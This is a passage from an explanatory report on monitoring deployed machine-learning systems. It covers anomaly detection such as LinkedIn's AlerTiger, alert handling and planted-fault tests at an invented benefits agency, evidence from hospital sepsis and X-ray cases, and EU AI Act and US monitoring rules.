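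2. A neural network forecasts today's value of each statistic, with an upper and a lower bound, from the previous 14 or 28 days and the day of the week. It ignores the latest three days, so that a new fault does not immediately become part of the forecast. A second network estimates the probability that today's value is abnormal. The system flags a value only if it is outside the bounds and this probability is at least 20%.
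3. Filters can drop anomalies that last less than two days, anomalies in models that receive under 3% of a product's traffic, and small deviations. The deviation must be at least 1.3 times the width of the forecast range, or about five standard deviations for normally distributed data.
4. The system combines everything it has found about a model into one emailed report to the model's owners, with charts and a measure of how important each affected input is.

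LinkedIn's design is deliberately slow. Its filters exclude infrastructure failures that disappear within a day, because other staff handle those through separate alerts. LinkedIn's published code handles only daily figures, with hourly ones planned. The size filter would not flag a fall in the agency's approval rate from 60% to 55%. The forecast also relies on recent weeks, so a slow decline could go undetected, as with any moving reference period.

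Xu and colleagues trained the system on anomalies that three teams had labelled by hand, then evaluated it on more than 1,000 models. *Precision* is the share of alerts that correspond to real problems, and *recall* is the share of real problems that trigger an alert.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlerTiger, no filters | 0.47 | 1.00 | 35 minutes |
| AlerTiger, all filters | 0.50 | 0.94 | Not given |
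| Prophet, a standard forecasting method | 0.44 | 1.00 | 14 hours |
| ARIMA, an older forecasting method | 0.45 | 0.94 | 88 minutes |

The evaluation data contained only 18 real problems, so the differences in precision and recall come from a handful of alerts. Without filters, AlerTiger raised about 20 false alerts and Prophet about 23. Adding all the filters removed about three false alerts but left one real problem undetected. Even detecting all 18 problems gives a 95% interval for true recall that extends down to about 81%. The recall figure also excludes an unknown number of problems that model owners neither identified nor acted on. The saving in computing time is much clearer than the differences in precision and recall.

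Two cases from LinkedIn's operations are more informative. In the first, a redesigned user interface changed the format of the tracking data, and nine inputs to one model shifted. After the alert, the model's owners found that the inputs were missing for affected members. They retrained the model on the new format and saw a significant gain in a business measure, though the paper does not give the size of the gain. In the second, several inputs to a new model had the same value for every member because the live system was filling in defaults. The owners found this while gradually increasing the model's traffic and fixed it before completing the release.

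### From an alert to a response

MLflow's *Alerts in ML Monitoring*, a guide from a machine-learning software project, recommends that every alert have a named owner and a link to a *runbook*, written instructions for handling it. The owner also needs the authority to act. If only the head of the agency can suspend the tool, and can't be reached on a Friday evening, the tool may keep running until Monday. Naveed and colleagues found 30 sources that described organisational problems such as unclear responsibilities and missing skills, almost as many as described trouble locating faults.

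Urgency should depend on the harm that could happen before someone acts. Statistical significance is a poor guide, because a highly significant change in the length of application forms may harm nobody.

| Level | Example at the agency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A server refuses everyone | Call the owner at once and take the server out of use |
| High | A group's approval rate halves | Start the checks the same morning and hold the group's refusals |
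| Low | Scores shift slightly and approvals do not change | Discuss at the weekly review |

On the night of Tuesday 3 March, the agency's search finds that second-language app users have an approval rate of 30%. The owner receives an alert on Wednesday morning and goes through the checks in this order:

1. Did every office and server send its records, once each?
2. Did timeouts, default scores or test requests distort the rate?
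3. Did anyone change the model, cut-off, form, app or data supplier?
4. Do the values that the tool received match the forms?
5. Did the mix of applicants change?
6. What do caseworkers find when they read some of the files?

The first checks take minutes, and a fault in the records would make the later comparisons meaningless. The third check reveals Monday's app update, and the fourth confirms that income values have changed before reaching the tool. The monitoring team has to find the cause before choosing a remedy, because the same alert can require waiting, retraining or repairing the data, as in the shopping-site example from Leest and colleagues.

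The agency can limit the harm before it finishes investigating by **holding decisions for human review**, which is easiest when the alert identifies a small group. Caseworkers can check the 28 refusals that second-language app users receive each day, but checking all 800 daily refusals might create a backlog that delays everyone's payments.

**Rolling back** means restoring an earlier version, and it works only if the new version introduced the fault. Restoring the old scoring model would not help here, because it would receive the same garbled incomes. The agency has to withdraw the app update instead. When a new scoring model is at fault, staff should restore both the old model and its cut-off, because the same score can mean different things in different versions. If the provider hosts the model, the contract has to guarantee that the old version stays available.

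**Changing the cut-off** is quick but can hide a fault. The app's error reduces approvals by 12 a day. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.494 would bring the overall rate back to 60%, mostly by approving other people who scored just below the line. Most of the people with garbled incomes would still be refused. A new cut-off makes sense when a shift affects everyone equally and the agency understands it. For example, if a software update lowered every score by 0.02, a cut-off of 0.48 would reproduce the old decisions.

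Switching off the tool stops automated errors, but the agency then needs another way to decide 2,000 applications a day. If caseworkers can handle 400 a day, the backlog grows by 1,600 a day. The agency should decide in advance which applications come first, such as those from people with no other income.

None of these responses corrects the decisions already made. The log lists 80 second-language app users who applied on Monday and Tuesday, and the tool refused 56 of them. Staff restore the incomes from the original forms and score all 80 applications again, which should produce about 24 more approvals. The applicant from 10:14 on Tuesday now scores 0.62, and a caseworker approves the application on Thursday.

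### Too many alerts, and automatic retraining

To limit alarm fatigue, the software should combine alerts that begin together into one message, as AlerTiger does for each model. Naveed and colleagues suggest adjusting thresholds based on which alerts staff confirmed or dismissed, and checking a sample of cases that raised no alert. Without that sample, every dismissed alert would be a reason to make the monitor less sensitive, and staff would not see what it had begun to miss.

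Automatic responses don't have to wait for a person, but in the literature that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, they are mostly limited to blocking unacceptable outputs and retraining the model. Retraining can turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. Suppose the income database sends monthly figures for several weeks, and the software automatically retrains the tool on files from that period. The new model learns to treat an income of 1,200 as near the limit. Its accuracy on current applications recovers and the alarm stops. When an engineer later repairs the database, the same income arrives as an annual figure of 14,400, about twelve times the limit the model learned, and the model refuses nearly everyone.

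Before installing a retrained model, the agency should test it on reviewed files from before the alarm. Those files contain annual incomes, so the test would expose the problem. LinkedIn's team also retrained a model after a data format changed, but it had already found the cause and knew the new format was permanent. Naveed and colleagues recommend introducing automatic responses in stages. The software first recommends actions, then acts with a person's approval, and acts alone only after its choices have proved correct.

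### Testing the monitor with planted faults

A broken monitor raises no alerts, and so does one that is watching a healthy system. A separate timer should therefore alert staff whenever an expected figure fails to appear. To find out whether a running monitor would catch a fault, the agency can plant some in a copy of a normal month's records:

- divide all incomes by 12 and run the tool again
- replace one server's scores with 0.5
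- turn 20 of group B's approvals into refusals each day
- deliver one office's records six hours late

The first three should raise alarms, and the fourth should not. Chance affects how long detection takes, so the agency should start each fault on many different days. It should also run the monitor on the unaltered month to count false alarms. For group B, it can compare the detection delay with the calculated two or three days. A much longer delay would suggest an error in the monitor or the log.

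Xu and colleagues planted one anomaly in each of 863 artificial series. All the methods they tested did better with larger anomalies and worse with noisier data, but the anomaly's length made little difference. The series followed simple shapes, such as waves and flat lines, so the test is weak evidence of how the methods would handle faults that affect several inputs in different ways. Naveed and colleagues recommend planting combinations of faults in different layers and recording whether the monitor identifies where each began, how long the diagnosis took and how much work it required.

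Some tests should include the staff who handle alerts. The agency could send marked test applications through the real app, with a planted error that only the monitoring system treats as genuine, and time how long the alert's owner takes to respond. This would reveal an alert that goes to someone who no longer works there, which replaying old records would not. Naveed and colleagues advise reviewing thresholds and reference data whenever the model, its data or the rules change, and the agency should repeat the planted-fault tests at the same time.

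## What evidence is there that monitoring catches failures?

A test with planted faults shows how a monitor handles faults that somebody thought of, but few people have studied how well monitors catch real failures in live systems. Naveed and colleagues looked for such evidence in their November 2026 review. Of their 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, and the other 16 report practitioners' experiences.

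| Evaluation | Sources | Academic publications among them |
|---|---|---|
| None, only claims about use in production | 45 | 3 |
| Offline, on a public dataset | 11 | 2 |
| Offline, on a private dataset | 11 | 10 |
| Controlled study with users | 2 | 1 |
| Live production system | 9 | 8 |

A third of the 24 academic publications include a live evaluation. Of the other 54 sources, most of which are vendors' websites, only one does.

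The team searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, and found 6,860 different items. Two researchers screened these independently and kept 60, then found 34 more by following citations. They excluded methods that practitioners had neither built nor used, which rules out much of the research on estimating accuracy without labels. The share of all published methods with a live evaluation is therefore probably lower than nine in 78.

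The count is also a poor guide to the quality of each evaluation. Naveed and colleagues did not grade their sources or check vendors' claims, and the two researchers who extracted the data each covered a different half of the sources. The label "live production" describes only where an evaluation took place. For example, the results of one live evaluation, of LinkedIn's AlerTiger, rest on 18 real problems. Most evaluations measure technical detection or running speed, and few measure the effect on staff or on the organisation's results. Only two of the 94 sources describe systems that monitor concept drift, the kind of change that a new income limit would cause at the benefits agency.

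Evidence is thinnest for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 come from outside the academic literature and 33 are tool websites. One vendor, Sentry, reports that more than 600 Anthropic engineers use its product and that teams resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster, but it gives no formal evaluation. Academic work still concentrates on models that classify cases or predict numbers, whose answers researchers can mark right or wrong. Generated text usually needs another model to judge it, and Naveed and colleagues found little evidence on whether such judges keep agreeing with users and experts as conditions change. One of the live evaluations does cover language models, but it tested Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful content and don't detect whether an assistant's ordinary answers have got worse.

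The review also covers little of the evidence from hospitals. It cites only one evaluation in healthcare, and its search required words such as "engineer", "developer" or "practitioner", which many medical papers may not use.

### Sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score is high. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many.

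In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues examined sepsis model alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They used the same alert threshold at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of each one's first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning, in days from the first case | Alerts a day | Patients in hospital | Patients with an alert |
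|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 953 | 10,159 | 9.4% |
| −14 | 956 | 10,001 | 9.6% |
| −7 | 894 | 10,189 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 921 | 9,830 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 911 | 8,593 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 1,042 | 6,861 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 1,363 | 6,634 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 1,478 | 6,475 | 22.8% |
| 35 | 1,504 | 6,536 | 23.0% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones.

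Part of the rise in that share came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would have risen from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

Those additional alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources, and that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

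A simple control chart might have detected the change before Michigan acted. In the eight weeks before the first case, the weekly share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. In the week beginning on day 7 it was 10.6%, 3.6 standard deviations above the average. A chart of the *number* of alerts would have shown nothing unusual that week because there were fewer patients. It would not have passed three standard deviations until the week beginning on day 21.

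This calculation has the benefit of hindsight. It pools 24 hospitals whose outbreaks began on different dates, and a single hospital's chart would have been noisier. Eight weeks are also too few to set reliable limits. After an alarm, the hospital would still have had to work out whether the model was failing or its patients were sicker. At Michigan, the nurses noticed the problem because they had to respond to the alerts. They would have had much more trouble noticing a model that had started issuing too few alerts.

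### Chest X-rays with stable accuracy and changing patients

The pandemic also gave researchers a natural test of drift detectors. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a three-site hospital system in Ontario. They adapted an existing model to recognise 14 conditions, then compared four ways to notice a change:

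- tracking the model's performance against the correct answers
- comparing condensed versions of the images
- comparing the model's outputs
- comparing images and outputs together

The main performance measure, AUC, barely changed when COVID-19 arrived. AUC here is the chance that the model scores an X-ray with a given condition higher than one without it, averaged over the conditions. The combined comparison of images and model outputs detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

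Kore and colleagues then created artificial shifts by changing the mix of patients, with 4,000 images in each sample. The combined method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but missed increases in inpatients or in patients aged 65 and over until the increase reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. Comparing outputs alone worked nearly as well as the combined method, which is useful for hospitals that can record a supplier's scores but cannot easily analyse the images.

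The combined method needed large samples. With 4,000 images, it detected a rise in the share of men only when the increase reached 40%. With 500 images, it did not detect even the largest increase. A small provider might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Counting can detect changes in a recorded attribute with far fewer patients. Among 500 patients, a rise in the share of men from 50% to 60% is about 4.5 standard errors, so an ordinary chart of patients' sex would show it. Methods that compare images are more useful for changes that nobody records, such as a new disease or a different scanner setting.

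Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, which they say is unsurprising because performance tracking has a different purpose. A hospital may care more about whether detected drift means that patients are worse off. The stable AUC could mean that the alarm was unnecessary or that the average hid a problem. When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, but results for individual conditions changed more. A score based on 14 existing conditions also cannot show whether a model handles a new disease safely.

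They recommend retesting the model after a drift alarm when correct answers are slow or expensive to obtain. If timely answers already show that performance has fallen, drift detection can help explain why but adds no safety. Drift detection can also alert a hospital that the sample it labels by hand no longer resembles its patients.

These experiments replayed old records, so no alarm could change a patient's care. Daily monitoring would also require correcting the significance tests for repeated use, which Kore and colleagues did not do. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) evaluates label-free monitors for chest X-rays by distinguishing shifts that a test can detect from those that matter to the model's task and those that do harm.

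### How often hospitals monitor their AI

In the review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a surveillance plan. The share of tools that are actually monitored could be higher or lower, because a manufacturer may carry out its plan badly, and a hospital may monitor a tool whose manufacturer has no plan.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a recent review of 12 studies of clinical AI without naming the review. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil's headline overstates this finding, because a project may have oversight that its paper does not mention. The sample is also so small that, even if the papers were complete and the projects typical, zero out of 12 would be consistent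 with up to about 22% of projects having such oversight.

Published guidance may be partly responsible. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications on developing and evaluating decision-support software for clinicians. None suggested involving health professionals in surveillance after release, although it was nurses who noticed the problem at Michigan.

Research on monitoring has grown quickly, but much of it does not involve a working system. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues found 39 relevant sources for *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024), with almost four times as many from 2023 as from 2019. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. They found one guideline, which gave limited advice on measures and statistical methods. Most sources used traditional medical measures such as sensitivity, the share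 of ill patients that a test identifies, but few explained why these measures suited monitoring.

For many devices, the original benefit is also uncertain. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports a search of trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The search linked only 34 devices to a registered prospective trial and found only three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. It may have missed trials whose records describe the device differently. If nobody has shown that a device helped patients, a stable monitoring chart shows only that the device is performing as it did before.

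### ECRI's contract with the FDA

ECRI, a US healthcare safety nonprofit, announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices (ECRI, 2026). Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said that ECRI would help develop a framework for evaluating devices and was looking for US hospitals to take part (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). The aim is to measure how devices perform over time in clinical use. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

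"Performance" here could mean a device's accuracy, measured by agreement with later diagnoses; clinicians' trust in it, measured by the share of its suggestions they reject; or its benefit to patients, for which deaths or readmissions would come closest to a measure. Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides. If a clinician only glances at an X-ray that software has interpreted, the hospital does not know how often such checks catch serious errors. Measuring the device and its reviewer together would help it find out.

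ECRI has also begun to receive reports of problems with AI through its existing network for reporting problems with medical devices. Somebody has to notice a problem to report it, so the network would be better at catching failures like the flood of alerts at Michigan than a gradual loss of accuracy. If the same hospitals both measured performance and reported problems, ECRI could see which failures each method missed.

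### Lending, hiring and public benefits

Naveed and colleagues cite three sources with evaluations in finance and one in government. They classify evaluations into 11 fields, which do not include hiring. The government source, a 2018 framework by Klaus Ackermann and colleagues for using machine learning in public policy, is one of the sources with a live evaluation.

Amsterdam's welfare pilot is the closest real case to the invented agency. Measurements in live use informed the city's decision to shelve its model. But the city was evaluating a planned pilot of limited length, not relying on an alarm during years of routine use.

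Lenders and employers cannot easily count wrongful refusals, because they only see outcomes for the people they accept. This problem, known as selective labels, makes it harder for them to show that monitoring catches failures. They may also be reluctant to publish evidence that their systems treated a group unfairly. A benefits agency can review refused applications, so it is a better place to test whether a monitor's alarms correspond to real mistakes.

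### Proven practice or reasonable assumption

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should be standard for clinical AI because models deteriorate, and serious harm may occur before clinicians notice. Some checks hardly need a trial to justify them. If a server starts refusing every applicant, counting its refusals will reveal the fault, and taking the server out of use will stop the harm. LinkedIn's engineers repaired two real data problems after alerts from AlerTiger.

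The benefit is less certain when there are more steps between an alarm and a remedy. Suppose a monitor detects 80% of serious failures, staff correctly diagnose 70% of those, and their remedy works in 80% of the cases they diagnose. Monitoring then leads to a repair in about 45% of serious failures. If complaints would have led to half of those repairs just as quickly, the monitor made a difference in only about 22%. Naveed and colleagues found much more evidence about detection than about diagnosis and repair. Monitoring can also do harm. In one case, automatic responses to alarms made errors in a weather forecast about 12 times larger.

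Published incidents cannot settle how well monitoring catches failures. Users' complaints were the main early warning of the faults in Claude in August 2025, and nurses raised the problem at Michigan. But a company may never report a fault that its monitor caught within minutes, so well-known incidents probably make monitors look less effective than they are. Vendors' success stories are biased in favor of monitors.

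The evidence justifies inexpensive checks for large, obvious faults. It does not yet show that drift detectors or searches for affected subgroups reduce harm in routine use. They may well do so, but most of the support comes from offline tests and from reasoning about how failures happen.

Audits of periods without alarms would reveal failures that a monitor missed, which audits of its alarms alone would not. Naveed and colleagues propose comparing samples of flagged and unflagged cases with later labels, expert reviews and incidents. Suppose a monitor covers 200 office-months (one office for one month) and raises an alarm in 20. Auditors find a real failure in 12 of those 20. They also check a random 60 of the 180 office-months without an alarm and find failures in three, which suggests about nine in all 180. The monitor's precision is 60% (12 of 20 alarms), and it catches about 57% of failures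 (12 of 21).

**Replays of past failures** would show whether a monitor gives earlier warning than staff do. Researchers would choose the monitor's settings using data from before a failure, run it on the later records, and compare the date of its first alarm with the date staff noticed the problem. They should also replay normal periods to check for false alarms, because a monitor that raises alarms constantly would appear to give early warning of every failure. Replays cannot show whether staff would have believed the alarm or chosen the right remedy.

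A randomised trial could test whether alarms reduce harm. Every participating hospital would run the same monitor, but at first only a randomly chosen half would see its alarms. An independent safety group would see every alarm and intervene in dangerous cases. The trial should randomise whole organisations, because a repair to a shared model at one office would also help the offices in the comparison group.

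Such a trial would have to be large. If repair times roughly follow an exponential distribution, researchers would need about 33 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that alarms halve the average repair time. With 40 hospitals and one serious failure per hospital every two years, the trial would take more than three years. Planted faults could give results sooner, as long as staff did not know about them and the faults could not affect patients. Hospitals that join a scheme such as ECRI's could also start receiving alarms on randomly assigned dates, so that all of them would eventually have the monitor.

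Studies of monitoring should mainly measure how many people receive a wrong decision before the system is repaired. Counting alarms instead would make the most sensitive monitor look best, even if its users had learned to ignore it.

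## What do laws and regulators require?

The European Union is making monitoring compulsory for many AI systems, although few studies show which monitors reduce harm. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies most of its duties to two classes of *high-risk* systems. The first is regulated products and their safety components, such as AI in medical devices, which fall under the product laws listed in Annex I. The second is the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and deciding access to essential public services. Annex III expressly includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits, so the invented agency's scoring tool would be high-risk.

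### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

| Article | Who must act | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Which fields to record, for most systems |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs | Metrics, thresholds and frequency |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan | Metrics, thresholds and frequency |
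| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | How much evidence turns an alarm into an incident |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match. For other systems, it does not explicitly require logs to contain input values, which the agency needed to trace the garbled incomes to its phone app. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for comparing one January with the next.

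Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but the Act does not set how often a deployer should check that the system is still that accurate. If the instructions recommended only "regular" checks, an agency that checked its overall approval rate once a quarter could argue that it had complied. A deployer with reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

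As currently worded, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" gather data, in proportion to the system's risks, and use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. "Actively" suggests that waiting for complaints is not enough. But the text could allow either weekly or yearly accuracy audits, and it could allow monitoring without subgroup comparisons if the provider could justify leaving them out.

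Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, according to the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text, *Article 73*. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), serious incidents also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count.

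These deadlines are poorly suited to statistical evidence. A daily chart could flag a sharp fall in group B's approval rate within days, but the file reviews needed to show whether the tool was refusing people who qualified take a month. The provider may send an incomplete report first, but it still has to decide when "awareness" began. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 that addresses this question, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The final version had not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* came out in summer 2026.

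The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. It should therefore save the faulty version and its logs before trying repairs.

### A voluntary template for the monitoring plan

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, removed that power. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The regulation's preamble describes this template as voluntary and says that providers should be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation.

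Providers do not have to use the template, but they must still have a plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The guidance is due three months before the main rules for Annex III systems take effect, so providers that wait for it will have little time to build the logs it recommends.

### When the duties begin

Published accounts disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act start to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 for both articles for regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives later dates for incident reporting under Article 73: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

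The disagreement arises because the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. The postponed sections define high-risk systems and set most of the rules for them. Under Article 113, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless the article sets another date, and it sets no other date for Articles 72 and 73.

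| Class of system | Articles 72 and 73 formally apply | Main high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as benefits, hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B products, such as aircraft and machinery | Not directly | Through separate product laws |

The formal date has had little practical effect so far. Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. Article 72 also requires providers to check compliance with requirements that have been postponed. The most natural reading is that providers will have to monitor and report from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the class of system, as Latvijas Banka states. But neither article includes those dates, so a cautious provider would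 prepare earlier.

For products, the formal date is now earlier. The original Act postponed their classification "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and the new text drops the quoted words.

The amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally exempts systems already on the market when the main high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the agency's provider first sold this model of the tool before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design, the monitoring duties could apply only from August 2030, while a private lender's model could stay exempt indefinitely under the same conditions.

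This gives providers a reason to delay redesigning a model, even if its performance has declined. It is unclear from the text whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change of design.

### Permission to use sensitive data

EU data protection law forbids processing data about ethnicity, religion, health and a few other *special categories*, with limited exceptions. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the article has applied since the Omnibus entered into force. The agency can therefore rely on it now, whether or not the law already classifies its tool as high-risk.

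Article 4a permits this processing only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The organisation must restrict access, protect the data, record its reasons and comply with ordinary data protection law. The article expressly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias, nor any duty to look for it in systems that are not high-risk.

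Two conditions complicate continuous monitoring. The first forbids passing the data to other parties or giving them access to it. The agency therefore could not send the provider each applicant's ethnicity, and a hosted monitoring platform might also count as another party. The agency could instead compute approval rates itself and send only totals large enough that no applicant could be identified.

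The second requires deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A monitor needs group codes for new applicants for as long as it runs. The agency could delete each day's codes after adding them to daily counts of applications and approvals. It would keep its charts but could no longer search old records for combinations such as ethnicity and device.

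Age, sex and nationality are not special categories in themselves, so comparisons like Amsterdam's generally do not depend on Article 4a.

### What the provider and the deployer each know

The software company and the agency each have information the other needs to interpret an alarm well. The company knows when it changed the model, how it trained it and what other customers have reported. The agency knows who applied, which decisions caseworkers reversed and when Parliament changed the income limit. Without the company's information, the agency couldn't link a fall in approvals to an unannounced update made the same day. The company, in turn, has no labels that would show a drop in accuracy after the law changes.

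A provider can also detect some faults much faster by combining customers' figures. A fall in the approval rate from 60% to 59% takes about 21,600 applications to reach three standard errors, or 11 days at the agency. If ten agencies of the same size used the tool and the update affected them all, together they would process that many applications in just over a day. The provider would have to compare each agency with its own past, because normal approval rates differ between agencies.

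The Act only partly guarantees this exchange. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Article 25 does require a written agreement, but between the provider and the companies that supply its models or components, with an exception for some open-source suppliers. It requires no equivalent contract with the deployer. The agency's purchase contract should therefore cover at least the following:

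- The provider announces every change to the model, software or default settings, with a version number and date.
- The provider supplies reference error rates, including rates for groups where it has them, and explains how it measured them.
- The agency can export complete logs in an open format.
- The agency returns daily totals by model version, along with the results of reviewed files.
- Both sides name someone to receive urgent alerts, with deadlines that leave time for an incident report.

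A deployer can also legally become the provider, for example by making a substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's text defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An agency that retrained the tool on its own files might have to take on the provider's monitoring duties. The original company would have to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

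### Continuous duties and periodic audits in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Its rules depend on who uses a system and for what, and several changed in 2026.

| Field | Continuous duty | Periodic or one-off duty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Monitor high-impact AI | Tests and an impact assessment before use, then periodic human review |
| Medical devices | Handle complaints and report serious events | Review before sale, for many devices |
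| Banks | Monitoring recommended, not legally required | Validation recommended |
| Lending | No general duty to monitor models | None specific to AI |
| Hiring tools in New York City | None | Independent bias audit every year |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Keep records | Notices and explanations for individual decisions |

**Federal agencies** follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place, including ongoing monitoring for worse performance and adverse effects. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum sets no metrics, thresholds or review interval, although its 2024 predecessor called for human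 review at least once a year. The memorandum does not bind state or city benefits agencies.

**Medical device** manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. Since February 2026, the agency's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to collect feedback after sale. Neither rule generally requires them to keep measuring a model's accuracy. The FDA can order follow-up studies of particular devices, and its draft guidance from January 2025 encourages manufacturers of AI devices to plan performance monitoring. The FDA's contract with ECRI may produce better data but does not put a duty on manufacturers.

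**Banks** long followed SR 11-7, guidance from 2011 that recommended ongoing monitoring, comparing predictions with outcomes, and reviewing each model at least once a year. In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced it with guidance that leaves more to each bank's judgement of risk. The new guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's loan-scoring model but may not cover its chatbot.

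**Fair-lending law** prohibits discrimination in credit but does not prescribe a way to monitor for it. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed *disparate impact* (liability for neutral practices with unequal effects) from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective that July. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, and unequal effects can still matter under housing law and some state laws. Outside mortgages, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants about race, so many lenders can compare racial groups only by inferring applicants' race. Article 4a gives European organisations a narrow legal route to better data.

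**State and city laws** rely mostly on notices, records and audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have had them independently audited for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law prescribes the ratio used to compare these rates but sets no minimum, such as four-fifths, that a tool must meet.

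An annual audit can miss a recent fault almost completely. Suppose the agency had an annual audit, and group B's approval rate fell from 54% to 44% for the last 20 days of the year. The group's average for the year would still be about 53.5%, and the rate ratio would fall only from 0.89 to 0.88. If the fault began just after an audit and went unnoticed until the next one, the group would lose about 7,300 approvals. A daily chart would typically detect it after 40 to 60 lost approvals. But an outside auditor might object to the long-standing gap that the agency's own chart uses as its baseline.

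Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required organisations to review high-risk systems for discrimination every year, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, which applies from January 2027, focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and offering correction and human review. In California, employment rules in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. These records make a later investigation possible, but the rules don't require anyone to review them while the system is running.

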